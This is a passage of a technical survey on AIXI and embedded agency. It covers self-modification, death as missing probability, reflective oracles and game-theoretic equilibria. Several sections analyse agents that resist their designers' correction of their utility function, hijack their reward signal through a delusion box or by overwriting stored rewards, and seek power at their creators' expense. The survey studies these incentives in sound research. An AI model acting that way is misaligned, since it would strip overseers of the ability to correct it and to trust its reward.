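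A short fixed program wins the $100, but AIXItl, the computable agent that selects among programs of limited length and running time, never does, however many times it plays. It fails because it controls only the contents of Rob's output register, while Omega's test also concerns the registers that hold AIXItl's program. Soares acknowledges that someone could design a game to defeat any particular agent, but says that this one does not single out AIXItl, since any agent able to rewrite its registers could pass the test.

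He offers a more realistic game in which Omega reads only a thermometer. If both players cooperate, each gets 2. If Omega cooperates, Rob can instead exploit it, getting 3 and leaving Omega with 0, but working out how takes a long calculation that heats up his hardware. If Omega defects, both get 1. A cautious Omega defects whenever Rob gets hot, so Rob should cooperate without calculating much. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every action, even to cooperate, so it heats up, Omega defects, and it gets 1 where a simpler agent gets 2.

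Hutter's claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent with the same time and length limits therefore does not apply to agents inside their environments. Soares presents this as a limitation of the model, not a reason to discard it.

Wyeth thinks such situations almost never arise in practice. He compares the register test to a doctor who will cure a patient only if a brain scan shows a particular pattern. Most people would fail, because they cannot control individual neurons and can at best direct their thoughts. He suggests giving an approximation of AIXI a similar ability to direct its thoughts. An inner program would choose which computations to run in a mental workspace and receive their results as percepts. He recommends ordinary security and cryptography to keep opponents from reading the rest of the agent's code.

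The workspace could solve the register game if Omega inspected only the workspace's registers. It would not solve the heat game unless the inner program also ran cool, because that program's own calculations remain outside its control. Soares had considered connecting AIXItl's output to its source code, but observed that the result would no longer be AIXItl. Few of the results proved about AIXI would then apply, since an agent that rewrites itself might not even keep a model of its environment. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents based on AIXI whose code the environment can read and overwrite.

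### How far the critics and defenders have got

Wyeth collected his replies in an essay originally titled as a rebuttal to nearly all criticisms of AIXI. He later changed the title, calling the original a "drastic overstatement". He now considers many of the criticisms roughly correct but not formal enough. He also grants that AIXI does not model an agent that improves itself, but he still expects that some small modification could fix the problems of embeddedness.

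Few proofs exist on either side. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter note that researchers had usually assumed without proof that the most direct repair, a single universal prior over actions and percepts together, would fail. Demski and Garrabrant admit to using AIXI as "a bit of a foil" and say that they want to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei.

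## Endings, changes to the agent and the reward signal

A physical machine can break down, rewrite its own program or tamper with the device that delivers its reward. AIXI's definition includes none of these events, but theorists have studied all three by slightly changing the model or sometimes just reinterpreting it.

### Missing probability as death

AIXI's class includes semimeasures, environments whose percept probabilities can sum to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies. After history h_t and action a_t, this probability is

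L(h_t a_t) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h_t a_t), summed over all percepts e.

If no percept arrives, the policy has no new history to act on, so the interaction is over.

One could instead model death as a state the agent can never leave, where every action brings the same percept with reward 0. Martin and colleagues convert any semimeasure ν into such an environment by assigning the missing probability to the death percept. This leaves the value of every policy unchanged, because the death percept adds no reward. An agent can therefore take its death into account when planning without an explicit concept of death.

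Nobody chose 0 as the value of death, so it is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent receives a reward of −0.5 in every cycle while it continues, and one action is certain to end the interaction. With normalised discounting, continuing has value −0.5 and ending has value 0, so the agent ends the interaction. If we add 1 to every reward, continuing has value 0.5 and ending still has value 0, so the agent continues. Adding a constant to every reward is sure to leave the agent's choices unchanged only when the environment's probabilities sum to 1.

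Martin and colleagues prove the general version for AIμ, which knows its environment. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If no reward is negative, it avoids such actions as long as another action has a value above zero.

They tentatively suggest a safety device based on this result. An agent with negative rewards would want to destroy itself, and would do so once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be dangerous. The device also requires the agent to expect its percepts to stop when its hardware breaks. As the anvil problem showed, the agent can't learn this from any history it can experience, so a negative-reward AIXI might not expect destroying its processor to end its negative rewards.

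### Why survivors come to feel safe

AIXI doesn't know the true risk of death, and surviving makes it underestimate that risk. Let μ be the true environment and μ_norm the same environment with its missing probability shared among the surviving percepts, so that death is impossible. Each time the agent survives a cycle, Bayes' rule gives

new w(μ) / w(μ_norm) = (1 − L) · old w(μ) / w(μ_norm),

where L is the true probability of death in that cycle. If L is always 1 per cent, the ratio halves about every 69 cycles. Only the agent's death could count as evidence in the other direction, and a dead agent does not update its weights.

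Martin and colleagues prove that, in a computable environment μ, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying in the next cycle, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero as its history grows. This happens however dangerous μ is, so AIXI's behaviour can increasingly diverge from that of AIμ. The theorem concerns only the limit, so it leaves open whether suitable experience could make AIXI nearly certain that it will die in a particular cycle.

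The theorem also does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. Suppose one action is always safe and another is a jump off a cliff. An AIXI that never jumps gets no evidence about the cliff, because μ and μ_norm make the same predictions for the safe action. It can keep believing that a jump would kill it while becoming certain that it will live forever.

### Missing probability as ignorance

AIXI's mixture loses probability because some programs stop producing output, but such a program need not describe a world in which the agent dies. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write that they know of no strong argument that a program's stalling tends to coincide with the agent's death. They consider it equally natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about how the history continues.

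Whether missing probability means death or ignorance matters once the agent's goal is more general than collecting reward. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to a whole history. If missing probability means death, u must also assign numbers to histories that end. If it means ignorance, u needs values only for infinite histories, but the agent needs a rule for averaging utility when some of the probability is unassigned.

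The rule they study is the Choquet integral. For utilities that are never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all thresholds b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the utility is guaranteed to be at least b. Suppose every infinite history has utility 1 or 3, and a hypothesis gives probability 0.5 to utility 1 and 0.25 to utility 3, leaving 0.25 unassigned. The utility is certain to be at least 1, so thresholds from 0 to 1 contribute 1. For thresholds between 1 and 3, the guaranteed probability is 0.25, so they contribute 2 · 0.25 = 0.5. The integral is 1.5.

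Assigning all the missing probability to the worst outcome gives the same answer, 0.75 · 1 + 0.25 · 3 = 1.5. In general, the Choquet integral is the lowest expected utility among all probability distributions that fill the gap. If the missing probability meant death with utility 0, the expected utility would be only 1.25.

The two interpretations can lead to different choices. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but has a probability of 1/2 of ending the percepts before the reward arrives. The reward of cycle t has weight 2^(−t). Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth

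2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. If it means ignorance, each missing reward counts as 1, the lowest reward in the example. This adds another 2/3, which brings the value of action 2 to 4/3 and makes it the better choice.

For standard AIXI, whose rewards run from 0 to 1, the interpretations agree, because the worst possible continuation gives a reward of 0 forever. They differ again if rewards run from −1 to 0. The Choquet integral then treats missing rewards as −1, so the agent that receives −0.5 per cycle prefers to continue. Adding 1 to every reward does not change this preference, because it adds the same amount to the integral for every policy.

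The Choquet integral also makes values easier to approximate. A program can start by assuming the worst about all unassigned probability. Any probability it then finds can only raise the estimate, so the value is lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter prove this for utility functions that are non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous, meaning sufficiently late events make little difference. Under the death interpretation, negative rewards can break this property because newly found probability may lower the estimate.

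The practical gain is modest, because limit computability was already enough to approximate an ε-optimal AIXI, and updating on a history often destroys lower semicomputability. Where lower semicomputability holds, it can help prove that AIXItl converges, depending on the strength of the proof system. Wyeth and Hutter also admit that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and suggest looking for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability instead.

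### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Soares objected that AIXI assumes it will remain AIXI. A machine that improves itself has to acquire hardware and change its own design while keeping its goals stable, and AIXI's definition cannot describe these changes.

In a companion to their paper on delusion and survival, Ring and Orseau studied agents that can change their own programs. Such an agent is mortal in a further sense, since the machine may keep running with a program that no longer pursues the original goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model such agents precisely in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function the agent will use in the next cycle.

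In one example, a chess-playing agent discovers that a bug in the text interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent expects an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps trying to win, but would play carelessly after the change and earn 0.1. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future.

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing its goal |
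|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Current or future | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | The current one | Current | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will be perfectly satisfied. The ignorant agent expects to play equally well afterwards, so it is indifferent to the change and may damage itself by accident. According to Everitt and colleagues, agents built on the assumption that their actions cannot affect them are typically ignorant. On this account, AIXI has no incentive to rewrite itself and no reason to avoid it.

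The realistic agent keeps its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The proof goes one cycle at a time. If a new policy would act worse after some possible percept, installing it would have a lower expected value than keeping the old one, so an optimal agent would not install it. The guarantee covers only histories that can occur. A new policy may behave badly after other histories, but the agent never reaches them.

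Bill Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent changes itself only when doing so strictly increases its value. Everitt and colleagues drop that condition, so their result also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

Their theorem assumes that the agent already knows what each change to itself would do, whereas a real machine would have to learn this, perhaps by making harmful changes. It also assumes that the percepts do not depend on the agent's program, which excludes Soares's trading game, in which Omega inspects Rob's registers and rewards him for rewriting them. Finally, the model ignores the time computation takes, so the agent has nothing to gain from becoming faster, although speed is one of the main reasons a real machine might rewrite itself.

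Even a realistic agent may give up its ability to choose. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an agent that is offered extremely high reward if it rewrites itself to repeat a default action forever. A utility-maximising agent should accept if the offer is genuine. If the agent is mistaken about the offer, it receives very little and can no longer correct the mistake.

Stable goals can also be a problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified utility function. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, the agent will have an incentive to stop that learning. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, such as the Thompson sampling that gives some agents their long-run guarantees.

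### Why an agent might take control of its reward

An agent that never changes its utility function may still change the percepts that function depends on. The chess agent could keep its goal and alter the chess program to report a win after every move. AIXI can consider such actions without any change to the theory, because its class of environments already includes those in which some actions determine later rewards. Only the designers assume that the reward will keep measuring success at the task.

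Hibbard writes in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* that Hutter himself discussed the possibility of an agent corrupting the source of its rewards. GreaterWrong's *Delusion Box* credits Yudkowsky with an early argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

Ring and Orseau model the possibility with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent can program the box to replace any percept with another. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it if the box exists. Using the box is worth more than P, because the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth less than P · r̄ + (1 − P) · 1, even if the agent could earn the maximum in worlds without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

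P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to become this confident. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for an agent that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Even this agent would not avoid the box, because the box does increase reward.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* cites this work for the claim that AIXI eventually degenerates into reward hijacking and so cannot be made to solve arbitrary tasks. The argument doesn't support a claim that strong, since AIXI may stop exploring before it discovers a delusion box. Whether it would look for one depends on how much reward it would expect to give up by trying.

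Suppose that a person watches a robot and types rewards into a computer, which sends them to the robot. Two hypotheses fit every reward so far: that the reward follows the person's judgement, and that it follows the number stored in the computer. The robot earns 0.6 per cycle by working. It could overwrite the stored number with 1, which would give it a reward of 1 forever under the second hypothesis. Under the first, it would lose one cycle's reward and then go back to work. If the second hypothesis has weight q and γ = 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile when

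q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.99 · 0.6 > 0.6,

which holds for any q above about 1.5 per cent. With γ = 0.9, q must be above about 13 per cent. If a failed attempt led people to switch the robot off for good, q would have to exceed 60 per cent.

The argument therefore holds only if the agent thinks of the second hypothesis and gives it a reasonable weight, a failed attempt would lose the agent little reward, and the agent can seize the signal and keep control of it. A prior that strongly favoured the person's judgement would prevent the attempt, but the stored number is at least as simple to describe, and it is what the robot receives in this example.

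In 2022 Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that advanced agents would intervene in how their reward is provided. Wyeth and Hutter cite them to support the view that, whatever kind of reward its creators gave it, AIXI would arguably seek power even at their expense.

An agent that controls its reward can still lose it if the environment can change the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a case where the environment can replace the program only with a "simpleton" that repeats one fixed action and sets its own reward to 0. The original agent can use a delusion box to receive a reward of 1 in every cycle as long as its program stays intact. If the box also lets it see real threats, its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue that real reward-maximising agents could behave in the same way under reasonable circumstances,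 but their argument covers only this special case, in which the agent already knows its environment.

### Goals that do not depend on a reward signal

Replacing the reward with a utility function does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper. Ring and Orseau consider three agents that receive no reward signal. The first tries to obtain observations showing that it has achieved a goal, the second tries to predict its observations correctly, and the third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment.

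The goal-seeking agent uses the box if producing the right observations is quicker than achieving the goal. The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show a sequence it can easily predict. Both run a risk that the reward-maximising agent avoids, because the false observations replace real ones and may hide threats to their programs. Only the knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing new about the outside world from observations it has programmed itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But their arguments are mostly informal, and few designers would want an agent whose only goal is to learn.

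A utility function over whole histories can also depend on the agent's actions. For example, it could give no credit for any observation that follows the agent programming the box. The designers would then have to identify every action that might amount to tampering, including ones they had never thought of.

Hibbard instead proposes calculating utility from the agent's learned model of the world. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at 20 degrees. If its utility depends on the thermometer reading, it can increase its utility by holding a heater next to the thermometer. This doesn't work if its utility depends on the room temperature in its model, because the model shows that the rest of the room is still cold. *Model-based Utility Functions* adds that an agent with this second kind of utility function would not choose to replace it with one that rewards delusion.

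The proposal depends on an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. But AIXI's models are arbitrary programs, and a program can predict every percept correctly without containing anything its designers would recognise as the temperature of the room. Someone still has to specify which part of the program the utility function should refer to, and a realistic agent would defend that choice even if it was wrong.

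## Environments that contain agents as powerful as AIXI

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the second gets it if they differ. Suppose the game repeats forever and each player sees the other's coin after every round. The second player is part of the first player's environment, so the first player's true environment depends on the second player's policy.

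If both players are AIXI, that environment is missing from the first player's class. Every environment in the class has probabilities that a program can approximate from below. AIXI does not randomise, so one side of the second player's next coin has probability 1 and the other has probability 0. A program that could approximate both probabilities from below could learn the coin in advance by waiting until one approximation rose above 1/2. No program can do this, because the proof that AIXI's actions are incomputable also works in this game, with an opponent who uses the supposed program to win every round.

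The first AIXI therefore gives its true environment no weight, and the convergence theorem does not apply. It may still predict well, for example if the second AIXI happened to show heads forever, which a very short program could describe. But the two cannot both learn to predict each other and act on their predictions, since the first would make their choices always match and the second would make them always differ, which is impossible.

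More computing power does not remove the difficulty. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers players with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program stops. Such a player can predict every ordinary program, but in general cannot predict another player with a halting oracle.

### The grain-of-truth problem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player could gain by changing only its own policy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε this way. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayes-optimal players in an infinitely repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium. Their proof assumes that each player knows its own payoffs, sees the others' actions and has a prior with a grain of truth about the others' policies.

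The grain of truth is hard to provide when every agent is Bayesian, because it requires a class of policies that also contains the Bayes-optimal policies for priors over that class. Finding a reasonably large class of this kind is the grain-of-truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the grain of truth property with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each cycle, two cooperators receive rewards of 3/4 each, two defectors receive 1/4 each, and a lone defector receives 1 while the other player receives 0. Each policy in the class cooperates until a certain cycle, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response is also in the class: cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon, then defect forever.

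Adding tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, breaks this property. Suppose both players have just defected, the discount factor is γ = 0.9, and the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability p. Defecting forever has value 0.25. The agent could instead cooperate for two cycles to see whether the opponent responds. Against tit-for-tat it gets 0 once and 0.75 from then on, a value of 0.675. Against any other opponent it gets 0 twice and then 0.25, a value of 0.2025. The attempt is better than defecting forever if

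0.675p + 0.2025(1 − p) > 0.25,

which holds for any p above about 10 per cent. No policy in the class ever cooperates after both players have defected, so the best response is outside the class.

Adding this more forgiving policy may not help, because players would then have to give it some weight, and the best response to the new mixture may again be missing. The same problem arises with classes of programs. If AIXI's class also included every program with a halting oracle, the Bayes-optimal agent for the larger class would need an even stronger oracle.

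*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, reviews several proofs that seemed to rule out a general solution. John Nachbar showed in 1997 that, for repeated games like matching pennies, no class of policies can meet all of these conditions:

- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
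- **Purity:** for every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an almost optimal response in the class.

Matching pennies shows roughly why they conflict. Suppose some deterministic policy is a best response to the first player's beliefs. By symmetry, the class also contains a policy for the second player that beats this policy in every round. If the second player uses it, the first player learns to predict the second player's moves and should start winning. But the original policy loses every round, so it was not a best response.

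### The question and the permitted answers

A reflective oracle gets round these obstacles by sometimes answering at random. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano define it for machines that can toss coins and consult the oracle themselves. A query consists of such a machine T, an input x and a fraction p, and it asks whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. In the version that also covers machines that may never stop, the oracle must satisfy these conditions:

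1. If T outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
2. If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the oracle answers no.
3. Otherwise it may give either answer, with any probabilities.

If T always outputs 0 or 1, the oracle is free to choose only when the probability of a 1 is exactly p.

This freedom prevents a contradiction. A program could query whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If q is the probability of a yes, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

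- If 1 − q is above 1/2, the oracle must answer yes, so q = 1 and the program never outputs 1.
- If 1 − q is below 1/2, the oracle must answer no, so q = 0 and the program always outputs 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so q = 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle may answer at random. If the threshold is 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.7.

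The oracle also handles machines that may run forever without producing an output. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.5 and no for p above 0.8. In the version that Wyeth and his co-authors use, it switches from yes to no at a single cut-off between these values, say 0.6. A program can find the cut-off by asking about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, halving the interval each time. Ten questions locate it to within 1/1024. Treating 0.6 as the probability of a 1 and 0.4 as the probability of a 0 divides the 0.3 probability of running forever between the two outputs.

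This repair, called completion, turns every machine into a proper probability measure. A program can therefore list a class of measures by listing all the machines, which was impossible for the ordinary computable measures. Completion does not determine whether a machine stops, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that no program can use reflective oracles to decide this in general.

### Why such an oracle exists

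The definition is circular because the oracle's answers depend on machines whose behaviour depends on those answers. The proof that the oracle exists starts with a guess about all the answers and all the machines' behaviour at once, then revises the guess as follows.

1. For each query, guess the probability of a yes. For each machine in each possible state, guess the probability that it will go on to output 1.
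2. Revise each machine's probability by looking one step ahead. If the machine tosses a coin, average the guesses for the two states it could move to. If it consults the oracle, use the guessed probability of a yes as the weight. If it stops with a 1 or a 0, use 1 or 0.
3. Revise each answer. The probability of a yes becomes 1 if the machine's guessed probability is above p, 0 if it is below p, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal.

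A reflective oracle is a guess that is one of its own permitted revisions. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that one exists. The theorem requires, among other things, that the average of two permitted revisions of a guess is also permitted. It also requires that if a sequence of guesses converges, and a sequence of their permitted revisions converges too, then the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the guesses.

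The program that contradicts its own forecast shows why step 3 allows any number at equality. Let x be its probability of outputting 1. On a graph of q against x, the program is the line q = 1 − x, and the oracle is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. The line passes through the gap in the step without meeting it. Allowing every value of q at x = 1/2 fills the gap with a vertical segment, which the line crosses at q = 1/2.

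Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a way to find an oracle, which this proof does not. At stage k, their algorithm considers the first k queries and answer probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). It runs the machines for at most k steps and rejects any table of answers that already breaks the conditions. Each table must refine the one from the previous stage, and the algorithm backtracks if no refinement passes the test. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the algorithm eventually stops changing its choice at any given stage, and the tables converge to a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracle is therefore limit computable, though the algorithm does not indicate when a choice has become final.

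### Predictors and agents in their own class

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses such an oracle to build a predictor that belongs to its own class of hypotheses. To predict the next bit, the predictor draws a completed machine at random from the prior and calculates the probability that this machine would have produced the data so far. It keeps the machine with that probability and otherwise draws again. Once it keeps a machine, it outputs that machine's next bit. The chance that it ends up with a given machine is proportional to the machine's prior probability times the probability that the machine would have produced the data, as Bayes' rule requires.

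The whole procedure is a machine with access to the oracle, so an environment can contain it. One such environment outputs whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. Solomonoff used an environment like this to defeat every computable predictor, but the reflective predictor learns to give each bit probability 1/2. These probabilities are correct because the environment has to query the oracle to find out which bit is less likely, and it gets a random answer.

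Being in its own class also helps the predictor with data that follow a rule only part of the time. Suppose every second bit repeats the bit before it, while the others follow no computable pattern. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that Solomonoff's unnormalised M can fail to learn such a rule. The reflective predictor can include a hypothesis that uses the rule for every second bit and the predictor's own forecasts for the rest. If this hypothesis has weight w, the predictor gives the whole sequence at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it. The forecasts for the patternless bits are the same on both sides and cancel. The product of the predictor's probabilities for the repeated bits is therefore at least w, so those probabilities must approach 1.

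Chiang and Wyeth study a similar question about "sleeping experts", forecasters that predict only some of the time. They argue that the ordinary universal distribution can use such experts only in a weak sense and that the reflective version does better.

Reflective AIXI extends the idea to actions. An exact ideal agent must recognise when two actions have equal values, which made AIXI harder to compute than its values alone. With an oracle, the agent doesn't need to detect ties. To compare actions a and b, whose values lie between 0 and 1, it describes a machine that outputs 1 with probability

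½ + ½ · (V(a) − V(b))

and asks whether this is above 1/2. If V(a) = 0.7 and V(b) = 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes a. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either action is optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares each with the best so far.

The resulting policy is another machine with access to the oracle. Reflective AIXI can therefore give positive prior weight to a world that contains other reflective AIXIs, which AIXI could not do for a world that contains other AIXIs.

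In matching pennies, two such players who know each other's policies must each show heads with probability 1/2. If the second player showed heads more often, the first would always show heads, and the second would then always show tails. The players get their randomness from the oracle, which answers at random because both actions are equally good. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium in a one-off game, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

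### Learning to play an unknown game

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein consider agents that don't know the game or each other's policies. Each agent's class of environments contains every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate, including those with other agents in them. An agent doesn't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

A Bayes-optimal agent can play badly even when its class contains the true environment, because Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors also apply here. In matching pennies, suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and the second wins the rest. Each could win every round by changing its own policy, but if each player's prior gives enough weight to a world where any change brings a reward of 0 forever, neither will change. Both players predict their rewards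 correctly and are Bayes-optimal, but they never approach an equilibrium.

This does not contradict Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes that the players know the game. A player who knows the rules of matching pennies cannot believe that showing tails once will end all rewards whatever the other player does.

Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid the problem because they keep acting on hypotheses that the current best policy would ignore. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that, with some limit computable policies of this kind, the probability that an agent's policy is within ε of its best response tends to 1 in every computable game and for every ε > 0. This holds for each agent, so the group approaches an ε-Nash equilibrium.

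The equilibrium covers only the situations that arise. The agents may never learn what the others would have done after a different history, so they may respond badly if such a history occurs. Convergence also does not mean that the agents collect much reward. An agent in a trap still counts as optimal, as it does under asymptotic optimality for a single agent, and two agents that defect forever in a repeated prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium.

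### What the 2025 version adds

The 2016 paper claimed that its class also satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for Bayes-optimal players in a known repeated game. Wyeth and colleagues point out that it did not prove this or construct the class of policies that the theorem needs. They do both, and show that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

Their construction allows priors that a program can approximate only from below, including the usual preference for short programs. The weights in such a prior may sum to less than 1, so the machine that represents the mixture queries the oracle about its own completed probabilities and uses the answers in its calculation. The resulting policy is in the class and dominates every policy in it, just as ξ dominates the environments in its own class.

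Thompson sampling needs a more restricted prior, because an agent that samples an environment using weights that sum to less than 1 might never get one to act on. Wyeth and colleagues therefore prove the result for unknown games only when the weights sum to exactly 1 and can be calculated to any precision. They also extend the theory from binary symbols to any finite sets of actions and percepts.

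Nachbar's theorem does not rule out their class because the class violates purity. If all the machines are numbered, a policy can use the oracle in cycle t to find out what machine t would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is computed by some machine t, and in cycle t it takes an action that the opposing policy never takes in that cycle, so none of them can replace the opposing policy throughout the game.

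In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young gave a different argument against the idea that rational players can learn to play an equilibrium. If we add a small random amount to each payoff in matching pennies, a player's two actions almost never have exactly the same value. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and a predictable player loses. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it cannot include every real-valued change to the payoffs. In the games it does include, the oracle can set the completed probabilities so that the two actions have exactly equal value. The reply is sound, but the result depends heavily on an oracle that can balance the players' beliefs perfectly.

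### Unlimited computation and a shared oracle

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. A real predictor cannot settle every mathematical question about another predictor's program, so it remains uncertain about some of them. The limit computable oracle makes approximation possible only in principle.

*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a computable variant of reflective oracles that answers questions only about machines with short running times. These machines may consult the same oracle. The post suggests that this could probably support a reflective version of AIXItl, but does not construct one.

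The agents must also share one oracle, which would be a problem even with unlimited computing power. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road and each gets a reward of 1 if both keep to the same side. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, so a reflective oracle exists for each. If the first driver consults an oracle for left and the second an oracle for right, each confidently expects the other to match its choice, and they collide. In a repeated game, the first driver could learn that the second always keeps right, but its class might not include a more complicated policy that depends on the second oracle.

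Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption that is hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They find it easier to defend when one agent uses the same oracle to model both its environment and itself.

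## Models that do not assume a fixed boundary

An agent with a reflective oracle can predict other agents like itself, but it still exchanges actions and percepts with the world through fixed channels. Several theories start from a world without such channels. Some treat the agent as part of that world, while others treat the split between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide it.

### An agent on the environment's own tape

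In 2012, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed the channels from AIXI's definition step by step.

1. Start with AIXI. Nothing limits its computing, so a machine built to its definition would calculate forever and never act.
2. Limit the program to a certain number of bits and a certain number of computing steps per cycle. If it produces no action in time, a default action replaces the missing one. This follows Stuart Russell's idea of bounded optimality, which asks for the best program that a given computer can run. The program also outputs its own successor, which runs in the next cycle.
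3. Move the program and its memory into the environment. The agent now only proposes a successor, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. The environment can write observations straight into that program's memory, so separate percepts are no longer necessary. An outside computer still runs the program, with no limit on time.
4. Let the environment run the program as well.

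After the last step, the agent is a string of bits, π_t, which the environment changes as it changes everything else. If ρ gives the probability of each next string, the value of a history of strings is

V(π_1:t) = Σ ρ(π_(t+1) | π_1:t) · [γ_(t+1) · u(π_1:t+1) + V(π_1:t+1)], summed over π_(t+1),

where u is a utility between 0 and 1 and the weights γ discount the future. The best agent is the initial string π_1, of at most l bits, with the highest V(π_1). The limit l stands for the amount of code that programmers are willing to write. Later strings can be longer if the environment lets them grow.

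This recursion has no maximum, while AIXI's has one for every cycle. The only choice is which π_1 to use, and it is made before the interaction starts. The agent may still deliberate later, but its deliberation is then one of the physical processes that ρ describes.

Orseau and Ring illustrate the idea with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule depending on their neighbours. The initial string sets the cells in one square. The utility is 1 while a particular pattern in the square, the agent's "heart", stays intact, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart, so the best initial string is the one whose heart survives longest on average. The agent might protect its heart by dodging gliders, and could drift away from its original cells, which may leave no clear line between the agent and the rest of the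 grid.

This definition covers both of Soares's games against Omega. The heat of the agent's calculations and an inspection of its registers are ordinary events under ρ, so a program that overheats or fails the inspection has a lower value. The definition doesn't need a special theory of self-reference, because Orseau and Ring compare programs by their results, whether or not the programs reason about themselves.

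Very little follows from the definition. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* grants that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but objects that it assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence. The Game of Life illustrates this objection. If the heart is a square of four live cells, which is stable by itself, and no glider ever comes near, those four cells already have the highest possible value, even though they neither predict nor learn anything. AIXI's definition, by contrast, specifies how each percept changes the agent's beliefs, and the bounds on its prediction errors depend on that. Orseau and Ring concede that their formula hides the interaction loop, which makes it harder to reason about what an agent does, and that they know too little about ρ, the universe we live in.

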